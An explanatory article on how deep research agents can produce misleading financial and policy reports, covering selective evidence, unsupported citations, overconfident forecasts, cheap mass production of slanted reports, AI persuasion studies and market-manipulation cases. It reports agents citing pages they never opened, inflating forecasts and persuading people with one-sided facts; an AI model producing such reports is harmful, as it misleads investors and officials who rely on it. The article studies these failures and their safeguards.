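# Misuse of deep research agents: selective evidence, overconfident reports and the safeguards against them

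## What deep research agents do and how their reports can mislead

A deep research agent is an AI system that plans how to answer a question, searches and reads documents over many steps, and writes a cited report. A chatbot usually replies within seconds, but a deep research agent works for several minutes or longer and returns something closer to an analyst's memo, with headings, figures and links. Google announced one in 2024, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity followed in 2025. Their speed is useful, but it also lets someone who wants a particular conclusion get a long, well-referenced case for it within minutes. Someone with no such aim can also receive a one-sided report without noticing.

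### From question to report

A deep research agent starts with a plan that breaks a large question into smaller ones. "Is this manufacturer a good investment?" might become questions about how fast its sales have grown, who its largest customers are and how much it owes. *Don't Stop Early* (2026), a paper on research systems for companies, puts this step before any searching so that the sub-questions follow from the task rather than from whatever a search engine returns. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes the outcome they need, the system proposes a plan, and the user can edit it before the research begins.

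After that the agent runs a loop. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces it to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, stop. A search brings back a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. The agent picks some of them to open, reads them, and uses what it finds to search again. At some point it judges that it has enough. The model then writes the report, a step that the paper expresses as

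$$r = f_\theta(q, \mathcal{D})$$

where $q$ is the question, $\mathcal{D}$ the documents the agent has gathered, $\theta$ the model's learned parameters and $r$ the report. The formula is modest but has an awkward consequence: a document that never entered $\mathcal{D}$ can influence the report only through whatever the model retains from training.

The agent decides how much goes into $\mathcal{D}$, and it may be less than the length of the report suggests. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for these agents, allowed nine models up to 200 searches and page visits per task, and each task required 64 separate answers. On average, the models used between 25 (Claude Opus 4.7) and 42 (GPT-5.5) searches and page visits per task, less than one per answer.

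Agents also differ in whether they open pages. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026), two agents compared Microsoft and Alphabet in 36 runs. The agent running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra opened official documents and searched inside them. The agent running on Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 had a tool for opening pages but never used it, and wrote every report from search results. So a link in a report does not show that the agent opened the page.

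Mistakes made early in the research carry through to the report. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that the writing stage works with what the earlier stages produced, and that fluent prose can hide the gaps. Some systems add a second agent to review the draft, but this helps less than one would hope because the reviewer often has only the evidence that the writer had. It can catch contradictions in the report and still miss errors in the search.

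### Products and the people who use them

In late 2026 the best-known products are deep research in ChatGPT, Google's Deep Research and Deep Research Max, and the research modes of Claude and Perplexity. *TaxoBench* (2026) adds xAI's Grok DeepSearch and services from the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Xie and colleagues note that practitioners also use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex for open-web research. In TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026), a hands-on test from October, the four reports took four to seven minutes each and drew on 7 to 50 sources.

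Much of the work intended for deep research agents is gathering market intelligence, which is information about companies, products and industries used in business or investment decisions. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* recommends the agent for due diligence (the checks an investor makes before a deal), market analysis and the study of competitors. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, describe an agent that runs overnight to have due diligence reports ready for analysts by morning. They add that Google is working with the financial data suppliers FactSet, S&P Global and PitchBook. The sample tasks in OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a training page, include market scans and summaries of the regulations that apply to a company. Ordinary use also includes questions about government. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of 203 real-world tasks, has a category for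 policy and government data as well as categories for company research and financial markets.

The number of professionals who use these agents is harder to estimate. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 40% of respondents said their organisations use generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier, and research was among the most common uses. That figure covers all generative AI, so the share whose organisations use deep research agents is presumably lower.

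### The same tool for honest and dishonest work

Deep research is dual use, meaning that legitimate and harmful uses require nearly the same capabilities. A pension fund's analyst and a promoter with shares to sell both need searching, reading and clear writing, and neither has to type anything that looks suspicious. ChatGPT, for instance, lets users restrict the research to websites they choose. A lawyer who restricts it to the sites of courts and regulators may well get a better report, but a report based only on a company's own press pages will probably flatter the company, even though every link in it works.

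### Four defects in one short report

Suppose that Norvik Pumps, an invented maker of industrial pumps, is looking for investors, and that a deep research agent produces this paragraph about it:

> Norvik's sales grew 14% last year. Its newest pump uses a fifth less electricity than rival models. Service income rose 21%, two of the three largest customers renewed their contracts, and a second factory opened on schedule. Norvik will outgrow its market over the next five years.

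The electricity claim links to a trade magazine, and the other facts link to Norvik's annual report.

The sales figure is false. Norvik's sales rose 9%, from €400 million to €436 million, and the annual report has the correct number. A refuted claim is one that matching evidence directly contradicts. It is the easiest defect to deal with, since one person can settle it in a minute with one document.

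The claim about electricity is instead unsupported, meaning that the report's own sources do not back it. The magazine article announces the new pump but gives no figures on power consumption. The claim may still be true, since a laboratory could have measured that saving. Conversely, a claim can match its source exactly and be false because the source is wrong. Rasheed and colleagues trace mismatches between claims and sources to retrieval software, which ranks passages by how similar their wording and topic are to the query. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" therefore brings up papers that mention both, including those that found no effect. Similarly, an article about the pump is close enough in topic to be cited for a claim about its electricity use.

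The sentence on service income, customers and the factory is true, and the annual report supports all of it. But the same annual report also shows that orders for the coming year fell 12%, and that the third large customer, which accounts for 30% of sales, has put its contract out to tender. The paragraph is an example of selective evidence, also called cherry-picking. This is evidence chosen, on purpose or not, so that it favours one conclusion more than the available evidence as a whole does. A reader who follows every link to the cited line will find no errors, and has to search for what was left out. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) makes the general point that a deep research agent's report can pass the usual checks even though the agent gathered a one-sided set of evidence.

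With the missing facts restored and the growth rate corrected, a fair conclusion might be that Norvik has been growing but that its next five years depend on a contract it could lose. The forecast that it "will outgrow" others is too strong for that evidence. Calibration is the match between how confident a statement sounds and how often such statements are right. If an agent writes "will" in twenty company forecasts and twelve come true, it sounds much more confident than its record justifies. One forecast alone cannot show this, because Norvik might win the tender and outgrow everybody even if "will" was too strong.

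Sometimes the calibrated response is abstention, which means stating that the evidence does not permit an answer. Xie and colleagues asked agents for the profit margin on a line of Qualcomm AI chips, a figure Qualcomm does not publish. After comparable searches, Qwen 3.6 Plus gave 52.3% and cited a blog post, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a range of 40% to 55% along with its estimation method, and Claude Opus 4.7 abstained, answering that the figure was not available.

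A single report can have all of these defects or just one, so ruling out one is little evidence against the rest. They do tend to occur together, though. DeepTRACE, an earlier audit that Rasheed and colleagues cite, found that deep research agents often gave one-sided and overconfident answers to debate-style questions, and that a substantial share of their claims lacked support in their own sources.

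### Deliberate misuse and careless reliance

The Norvik paragraph could have come about in two ways. A promoter who holds the shares may have left the tender out on purpose. Or a junior analyst may have asked an honest question, received an answer based on the company's good news because the agent found that first, and pasted it into a memo without checking. The text would be the same in either case. Deliberate misuse means that someone intends the report to mislead, or knows that it does and uses it anyway. Careless reliance means that someone acts on the report, or passes it on, without the checks that the decision deserves, but with no intent to mislead. The two often occur together, since a promoter's report does damage when readers rely on it without checking.

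There is good evidence that a slant can arise without bad intent. In some of the runs that Sharma and Suchdev recorded, the prompt asked for special attention to long-term growth without saying how to judge it. Neither agent asked what the user meant. In the reports that named a stronger company, the OpenAI-based agent weighed growth against risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while the Anthropic-based agent looked at the pace of growth and favoured Alphabet. Both criteria are reasonable, but the user had chosen neither, and someone with only one of the two products would not have known about the other answer. The study is small (one pair of companies, six runs for each prompt and agent), and because the agents had different tools and settings, it cannot show that the models caused the difference. It also did not test the successors to either model.

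An agent's choice of documents can also be biased without anyone intending it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested five versions of Claude, two of GPT-5.6, and Qwen3-Next. Changing the order of the search results shifted the outcome for all eight models, by 9.6 points for Claude Fable 5 and by as much as 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the task supplied the full evidence, the effect stayed within a point of zero for all except Qwen3-Next, which suggests that the bias arises while the agent is choosing what to read. Giving the agents a starting hypothesis shifted the outcome by more than 40 points for both GPT-5.6 models and by 34 for Qwen3-Next, but by no more than two for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. With some products, then, a user who mentions a hunch in the request may get a report that repeats it with citations. The newest models from Anthropic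 and OpenAI were not tested.

A one-sided report is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Better evidence lies outside the text, in who stood to gain, which websites the user allowed, and how many other reports the user generated and discarded. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists a result picked afterwards from many attempts as a weak basis for a claim, and someone who reads only one report can't tell whether it was picked this way. Carelessness and bad faith also need different remedies. OpenAI advises users to "validate before relying" and to review the underlying sources, which is sound advice for a careless analyst but doesn't stop a promoter who intends to mislead.

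### The risk in the words of the DeepWeb-Bench authors

In the ethics appendix to their May 2026 benchmark, Xie and colleagues warn that more capable agents can be misused for "scalable market intelligence, persuasive evidence cherry-picking, or overconfident analytical reports". They give this risk as one reason for providing source records that others can audit, giving credit for calibrated abstention, and restricting the benchmark to evaluation. Its terms rule out operational use, meaning the use of a report to make or carry out a real decision. The appendix also says that a test showing where agents fail may help people build more reliable assistants for finance, policy and science.

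This is only a warning, because the paper has no data on whether anyone has misused an agent. It measures how well agents answer hard questions (the best of the nine, GPT-5.5, scored 33%). Several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, have since been tested on *LifeSearch*, but that also measures quality.

The listed misuses also differ in kind. Cherry-picking and overconfidence are defects in a report, but gathering accurate market intelligence is a legitimate business activity, so the concern there must rest on the word "scalable". The safeguards also address some misuses better than others. Source records help readers catch false and unsupported claims, and abstention directly addresses overconfidence, but neither does much about selective evidence unless the records also include what the agent saw and left out. The terms of use apply only to people who work with the benchmark,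 so they don't restrict anyone who runs an agent for other purposes.

It is still unclear how large the problem is. Anyone who has to act on it would do well to start with the threat, meaning what low-effort research lets a misuser do that they could not do before. The harm comes next, because slanted reports matter only as far as investors and officials act on them. Checking the report in hand comes third, since the likely harm determines how much checking is worthwhile. Controls come last, because nearly every limit on a promoter also restricts a pension fund's analyst using the same tool, and such limits are hard to justify without knowing how much harm they prevent.

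## Estimating what cheap, large-scale research gives a misuser

A promoter who wanted a flattering report on Norvik Pumps could always pay an analyst to write one. The analyst would spend several days on the filings, the trade press and the rivals' accounts, and might refuse to leave out the company's fall in orders, because a misleading report can end a career. A deep research agent does the work in about five minutes. The promoter can order twenty reports in a morning, keep the three that read best, and order more when the news changes.

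The promoter mainly gains quantity, so the size of the threat depends on what someone can do with hundreds of reports that they couldn't do with one, and on whether the reports are convincing.

### A table of companies by questions

Market intelligence at scale is easiest to picture as a table in which each row is a company and each column is a question. An agent fills in the cells from public documents. With Norvik and two equally invented rivals, it might begin like this:

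| Company | Sales growth | Orders for the coming year | Share of sales out to tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik Pumps | 9% | down 12% | 30% |
| Oldervik Flow | 4% | up 3% | none |
| Kell Hydraulics | 6% | no figure published | 8% |

Analysts have kept small tables like this for decades. Size and freshness are what change. Suppose the table covers 500 companies and 20 questions, which makes 10,000 answers. An analyst who needs ten minutes for each answer would work for about 1,670 hours, or 42 weeks, and the first rows would be stale before the last ones were finished. An agent that spends six minutes on each company takes 50 hours, or five hours if ten copies run side by side, and its owner can run it again every weekend. (The timings are assumptions.)

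Most people who want such a table have good reasons. A pension fund may want to know which of its holdings depend on a single customer. A manufacturer may want to know which of its suppliers are short of cash. A regulator could look for companies that have quietly stopped publishing a figure.

*FINNEXTASSIST* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a table of this kind, with 64 listed companies from eight markets and 15,808 graded items, or 247 per company. The paper's own system, built for finance, scored 48.5 points and the best competing agent scored 38, both well short of full marks. Typical mistakes were taking a wrong revenue figure from a search snippet when the official filing had the right one, and dividing a share price in one currency by earnings in another. On a separate set of 50 questions about American company filings, the same system got 77% right, so a narrower table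 may be much more reliable.

Agents can also update the table, but how well they do it varies by task. In *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a new report each week on Microsoft, Tesla, Apple and Nvidia from prices, news and filings. They also traded, hedged and audited accounts. A different system led on each of these four tasks, and the strongest system overall, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 53.5 out of 100 on its weakest task. Someone who checks the sales column of a large table therefore learns little about the accuracy of its column on accounting errors.

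### Three routes to harm

One worry is that the owner of the table learns far more from public documents than anyone else can. They know on Monday that Norvik's customer has gone to tender, and sell their shares to people who will find out in a month. It isn't obvious that this is harmful, since careful readers have always had an advantage in markets and most people benefit when prices reflect public facts sooner. The case for harm is stronger when only a few can afford the tool, or when individually harmless facts add up to something that a company had good reason to keep private. Direct evidence is scarce. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies of AI in intelligence work with public sources. They found plenty of research on collecting and analysing material but little on verifying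 it, which an investor would also need to do to know which entries in the table are wrong. Their review covers security work and did not measure what an investor gains.

A misuser can also produce many reports that argue for the same conclusion, each written for a different audience. Engineers might get a report about Norvik's efficient pump, pension trustees a report about its steady service income, and local politicians a report about jobs at the second factory. All three would end with the same advice, and each could cite different documents.

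Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, showed how little effort such variety takes. They computed 31,460 candidate signals from company accounts, a signal being a number that might predict which shares will do well. Removing duplicates and signals with too little history left 17,074. Of these, 7,102 passed a first statistical test, 183 still predicted returns after an adjustment for six known influences, and 96 passed a comparison with more than 200 published findings. GPT-3.5 Turbo then gave each of the 96 a respectable name. Current assets divided by a measure of operating profit, for example, became "Operating Liquidity Margin". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three papers about each signal, 288 in all, using a different economic theory in each of the three to explain the same numbers. The statistics took about a day of computing, and the writing took minutes.

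Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* reports that in a later version, Novy-Marx and Velikov used Claude Opus 4.1 to write four papers on each of 95 signals, 380 in all, in roughly 12 hours, or less than two minutes per paper. They fixed the theory in advance for three of the four papers on each signal (for example, the slow spread of information among investors) and let the model choose it for the fourth. The statistics were genuine, but the model wrote each hypothesis after the result was known, a practice called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). Someone who reads only one of the four papers therefore sees a theory that the data seem to confirm. The university's headline may overstate the papers' quality, since the 2025 paper reported occasional invented references and its systematic evaluation of the texts was still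 in progress.

The third danger is that several reports from one author look like independent agreement. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Norvik will or won't outgrow its market, and that an honest analyst is twice as likely to write a favourable report if it will. After $k$ independent favourable reports, the odds are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times 2^k$$

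Suppose a reader starts at 50% on a claim, and one honest report raises the odds to 2 to 1. Five independent reports of the same strength would raise them to 32 to 1, or 97%. If one honest analyst wrote all five from the same evidence, they count as one report and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. If a promoter wrote them and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, they carry no information and the reader should stay at 50%. The five texts could be identical in all three cases, so the reader may not be able to tell from them which case applies.

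Machine-written papers can also inflate citation counts. Novy-Marx and Velikov calculated that if Google Scholar indexed one version of each of their 96 papers, Novy-Marx would gain at least 288 citations and Velikov at least 384. They can easily imagine whole fictitious fields of machine-written papers that cite each other. A promoter could do the same on a smaller scale with a handful of blogs, and a deep research agent that found them all might report a consensus.

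### How the reports compare with analysts' work

The reports can do much harm only if they aren't obviously bad. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents with professional equity analysts, who assess companies and advise investors on whether to buy the shares. The researchers, who work at JPMorganChase, collected 100 analyst reports by two firms on 25 large American companies, then had each agent write about the same companies and quarters in the same format. GPT-5 graded the analysis from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

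To score the forecasts, the researchers divided the gap between the forecast $F$ and the actual figure $A$ by the average of the two:

$$\text{error} = \frac{|A - F|}{(|A| + |F|)/2}$$

Had someone forecast 14% growth for Norvik, or sales of €456 million, when the true figure was €436 million, the error would be 20/446, or 4.5%. The results against one of the two firms were as follows:

| Author | Quality (1–4) | Average forecast error | Buy and sell calls right after 3 months | After 6 months |
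|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 2.84 | 17.1% | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 2.02 | 21.5% | 63.3% | 76.9% |
| Gemini (2.5 Pro) | 2.31 | 23.1% | 72.7% | 61.9% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 2.02 | 17.5% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| Perplexity (Sonar Reasoning) | 2.12 | 27.6% | 68.3% | 71.8% |

The analysts wrote better reports than the agents, especially in coherence and depth. Their average forecast error looks unimpressive only because they did very badly on free cash flow. Their error on revenue was 10.6%, compared with 18.7% for the best agent.

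The share recommendations are more surprising, since all four agents beat the analysts over six months. This result deserves some caution because the researchers generated the agents' reports after the event, with instructions to use only earlier sources. Almost all the agents' citations followed this instruction, but an agent can see a later headline in its search results without citing it. The sample is also small, and luck strongly affects share prices over six months.

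Two other results probably matter more to a misuser. The agents were optimistic without being asked to be. Their target prices were on average 10% to 34% above the actual price three months later, compared with 8% for the analysts. Many of their claims were also not supported by the sources they cited. The supported share was 86% for OpenAI's agent, 76% for Perplexity's, 70% for Gemini and 53% for Grok. The typical report therefore imitated an analyst's note fairly well, but its forecast was too optimistic and several of its citations didn't support its claims. Such a report would embarrass a bank but may be good enough for a stock promoter. The four agents date from 2025, and Haque and colleagues did not test their successors.

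### Whether dense facts persuade

A report's figures and references may persuade people simply because there are so many of them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told simply to be persuasive and by 10.6 when told to supply facts and evidence.

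The models were less accurate when they used more facts. Under the instruction to use facts, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Yet the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Llama 3.1 405B was told to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. This suggests that a one-sided set of true facts works about as well as a set with lies mixed in, so fact-checking may not stop a promoter.

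Newer models show the same link between volume and persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it vanished. Across the 13 conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

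*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found instead that the advantage of dense facts depends on the model. Its two experiments involved 19,145 people and seven models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5. The instruction to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made the GPT models substantially less so. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 shifted support by about 17 percentage points with a plain instruction and 13 with the fact-heavy one. Refusals were no obstacle, at least in that experiment, where the chatbots argued their assigned side in every conversation.

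All of this evidence concerns conversations, but a report is a fixed text. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which still implies a shift of about seven points from the message alone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an investment decision. Participants divided $1,000, or a similar sum, between two invented funds, one steady and one risky. Some then read one-sided cards, and others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which promoted one of the funds. More people changed their allocation in the intended direction after talking with the model than after reading the cards, even when the model's instructions ruled out deception and invented facts. Nobody in these experiments read a ten-page report with footnotes, so the effect of one is a guess,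 probably somewhere between that of a short message and that of a conversation. The experiments also left out the companies' newest models.

Tailoring, by contrast, did little. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model information about the person it was talking to added 0.4 points on average, and no tailoring method added more than one point. If that holds for reports, fitting each version to its reader would hardly matter, and the main use of many versions would be to get into different publications and pass for several authors.

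### Writing is cheaper than checking

*Illustration, with assumed numbers.* A report makes 50 factual claims, and a reader needs three minutes to open the source for each one and compare. Checking the whole report takes

$$50 \times 3 = 150 \text{ minutes} = 2.5 \text{ hours}$$

If the agent writes a report in five minutes and a conscientious reader needs two and a half hours to check it, checking takes 30 times as long as writing. At that rate, the promoter can produce twenty such reports in 100 minutes, and the reader would need 50 hours to check them.

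Fifty claims is a fairly high estimate. The agents' reports in Deep FinResearch Bench averaged between 19 and 27 claims, which would take about an hour to check. But three minutes per claim is only enough to compare it with the linked page, not to search for what the author left out or judge whether the argument is sound. When Haque and colleagues had experts grade the quality of reports by hand, each report took a grader tens of hours.

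Three things narrow the gap. A reader can stop checking a report at the first serious falsehood. Reports that argue the same point also tend to share claims. If 30 of the 50 claims in each report appear in all twenty, only 430 different claims remain, and checking them takes 21.5 hours. Most importantly, one person can publish a check that thousands of others use. Without it, each reader would need to spend 2.5 hours checking a report, and most will skip it.

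Language models can do part of the checking, which may matter more in the long run. Haque and colleagues already used them to extract the claims and compare each one with its sources. When models judged quality, their agreement with the human experts varied widely, from 80% of comparisons for GPT-5 to 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.

### What holds a misuser back

The promoter can now write twenty reports, but people have no more time to read them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so how many people see a report may matter more than how well it persuades. The conversations in their study lasted a median of 14 minutes and were with volunteers, conditions that are hard to reproduce outside a study. The effects also faded, with a shift of 12.9 points shrinking to 1.9 after five to ten months.

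This is a strong argument against fears of mass persuasion, but a weaker one against the fear that a report could sway three pension trustees, who are paid to read it and may vote the same afternoon.

Reputation is another filter. Novy-Marx and Velikov expect it to protect their field somewhat, because economists build careers on influential work over many years and have to face referees, seminars and requests for their data. A stranger can publish a blog post without any of these checks, but fewer people will trust it. The filter fails when a trusted person repeats the stranger's report without saying where it came from.

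Readers can become more careful, too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), short notices telling people that language models may present information selectively gave some protection, and such notices might also help *Science* readers and pension trustees. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an intent to persuade reduces persuasion. Unfortunately, a promoter will not disclose that intent. A label saying only that AI wrote the text seems to be useless, judging by earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

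Finally, everyone else gets the same tools. A small investor who could never have read the filings of Norvik and its rivals can ask an agent which customers are putting contracts out to tender. A journalist can use one to compare twenty favourable reports and see that they rest on the same four documents. Novy-Marx and Velikov note that the technology that makes it easier to test many ideas, and so to find false patterns, also makes it easier to replicate results. Hackenburg and colleagues add that small charities and grassroots groups could compete with richer rivals.

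These benefits offset some of the three dangers more than others. An information advantage shrinks as more people buy the tool that created it. Defenders can counter many versions of one argument reasonably well if somebody compares the versions. They are least able to counter false agreement, because an agent that reads public documents can show that five reports resemble each other but often can't show who wrote them. Defenders also have the harder job in all three cases, because a journalist's report has to be right, while a promoter's only has to convince. When agents cite unsupported claims, the journalist often has to check the sources by hand.

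## Judging the harm in financial markets

A misleading report on Norvik Pumps costs investors money only if enough people read it, believe it and trade on it to move the share price. Those who trade at the wrong price then lose money to those who trade against them, including anyone who took a position before the report came out. Most misleading reports probably fail at one of the early steps.

### From a report to a loss

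Suppose that Norvik's shares trade on a small exchange at €10, which is also what they are worth, and that a promoter quietly buys 50,000 of them. The promoter then publishes the flattering report under an invented name. Readers buy 200,000 shares at an average of €11.20. The promoter sells into that demand at an average of €11 and makes

$$50{,}000 \times (11 - 10) = €50{,}000$$

Two weeks later the excitement has passed and the price is back at €10. The readers have lost

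$$200{,}000 \times (11.20 - 10) = €240{,}000$$

The other €190,000 went to shareholders who happened to sell at a good moment and may never have heard of the report. The promoter's profit is a poor measure of the harm because it comes to about a fifth of what readers lost. The change in Norvik's market value is a worse measure. If the company has 20 million shares, a rise of €1.20 adds €24 million on paper, a hundred times the readers' loss. News stories usually give the change in market value because it is the easiest figure to find.

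The same thing can happen when traders bet that a price will fall. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less. Hindenburg Research, a firm known for critical reports on companies, gave the hedge fund Kingdon Capital Management a draft of its report on the Indian conglomerate Adani in November 2022. According to Global Relay's *The undercover hedge funds financing activist short sellers*, Kingdon began building a short position two weeks before publication and made $22 million, of which Hindenburg received a quarter. This doesn't show that the report was wrong, and short sellers have exposed real frauds. But an early position can be very profitable, and a report's author may truthfully deny holding any shares because someone else is making the trade.

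### The Citrini scenario and the fall of 23 February

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, an investment newsletter with more than 119,000 subscribers, published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It was written as an imagined memo from June 2028, after AI had replaced many office workers and consumer spending had collapsed. In the memo, American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has lost 38%. The next day the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 821.9 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 fell 1%. Several companies named in the essay, including Visa and Mastercard, also fell, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*.

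The essay was not the only likely cause of the Dow's 822-point fall on Monday. On Saturday, President Trump had announced that temporary tariffs would be 15%, up from the 10% announced a day earlier. Choe's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* lists this first among the causes of the fall. On Monday, Anthropic also released a tool for updating software written in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. IBM, which earns money from such systems, fell by 13%, or $33.78 a share according to *Stock Market Update*, a daily report by Briefing.com. The Dow is the sum of its members' share prices divided by roughly 0.16, so IBM alone accounts for about 200 of the 822 points.

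Investors were also nervous before the essay appeared. Software companies had lost around $1 trillion in value since the start of the year, and short sellers had earned an estimated $24 billion from bets against them, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds deepen short positions in software stocks* (2026). On 12 February, ten days before Citrini published its scenario, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on fears about AI, as Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. That was a larger fall than on 23 February.

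The essay probably contributed to the losses of the companies it named, but nobody can say how much. The losses are hard to interpret because Citrini had picked companies that investors were already worried about.

Alap Shah, the essay's co-author, did hold a position. He runs investments at Lotus Technology Management, and he told Bloomberg TV two days after publication that the firm generally bets against businesses it expects AI to disrupt. Taipei Times (2026) reported that Shah was surprised by the size of the reaction. Investors who believe a forecast usually trade on it, so the position doesn't prove bad faith, but readers would want to know about it before they sell.

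This was not a case of agent misuse, and there is no sign that an agent chose the evidence. The authors described coming up with the idea together, and the preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the text "a scenario, not a prediction". The case is still useful for assessing agents because it suggests that clearly labelling a vivid story as a scenario does little to stop people from trading on it.

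The correction also came quickly. Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms in the world, published a detailed rebuttal within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the firm pointed out, for instance, that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. Critics with large research departments respond to a scenario about the whole American economy, but they might not respond to a report on a maker of industrial pumps.

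### The dispute over "short and distort"

Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, tried to measure the harm from misleading financial articles written before chatbots were widely used. His paper "Short and Distort" (2020) covers 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on mid-sized and large companies, published between 2010 and 2017 on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors post their own analysis. On average, the company's share price fell around publication and then recovered. Trading in put options, which gain value when a share falls, rose on the day of publication. Mitts concluded that pseudonymous authors were probably trading on their own attacks, and estimated the total mispricing at over $20.1 billion. He argued that pseudonyms made this possible because an author with a bad record could start again under another name.

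Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters and so has a stake in the question, disagrees with Mitts. In *Distorting the Shorts*, Block (2022) examined Mitts's data and found that only 359 of the 1,720 articles, or 20.9%, came from authors who disclosed a short position. Their targets' prices fell and did not recover, which suggests that investors thought their criticisms were valid. Another 338 articles had no disclosure either way in the data.

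The low share of disclosed short sellers is weaker evidence than Block suggests. As Mitts has replied, a manipulator has every reason to hide a position, and the arrangement between Hindenburg and Kingdon shows that someone other than the author may hold it. Block's objection about earnings announcements is much stronger, because share prices and options trading move sharply when companies publish their results, whatever anyone writes online. Block removed the articles by disclosed short sellers, then separated the 402 remaining articles that appeared within ten days of an earnings announcement. Those 402 showed the V. For the other 959, the average fall from the day before publication to the day after was 0.27%, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Block adds that the V disappears when the minimum company value is lowered from $2 billion to $1.5 billion,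 and a real effect of manipulation should not depend on so small a change.

The two also disagree about whether $20.1 billion is a lot. Block calculates that it is 0.02% of the combined market value of the companies at the time of each attack, like a loss of $20 for someone with $100,000. The average is about $11.7 million for each of the 1,720 articles. Neither figure measures what investors lost because, as with Norvik, a change in market value becomes a loss only for people who trade at the wrong price, and usually only a small part of the shares changes hands at that price. Block's percentage is also an average over many large companies, so it can hide a few attacks that did serious damage.

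Block and Mitts both have money at stake. Block profits when people believe critical reports, while Mitts, according to Block, has been a paid consultant to companies that short sellers had targeted. Judging by the evidence in the rebuttal, $20.1 billion is not a sound estimate of the damage from manipulation. Such attacks may still do harm, because Mitts's sample leaves out the small companies whose prices are easiest to move, and which Block says are the usual targets of activist short sellers. The sample also contains no flattering reports of the Norvik kind. Deep research agents matter here mainly because they make it easier to establish a new pseudonym, with a back catalogue of well-referenced articles that would once have taken months to write.

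### Recent cases, sorted by defect

Financial mishaps involving chatbots result from different defects, and it takes different checks to catch them, although journalists tend to label all such mishaps "AI fraud".

In June 2026 the Chinese broker Founder Securities published a report on the property market, which stated that China's State Council had met on 7 June 2026 and called for new measures to support housing. *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026), an article in China's Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), traced the passage to the government's account of a meeting on 7 June 2024. The Council held no such meeting on 7 June 2026, and its meeting on 5 June did not deal with property.

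The claim has been refuted, and the mistake could cost money, because an investor might buy property shares on news of support that is two years old. The newspaper reported no effect on prices, and nobody has established how the date went wrong. People in the industry suspect that an analyst used an AI tool and accepted its output without checking. The error does look typical of a language model, but a tired person copying from an old file could also have made it.

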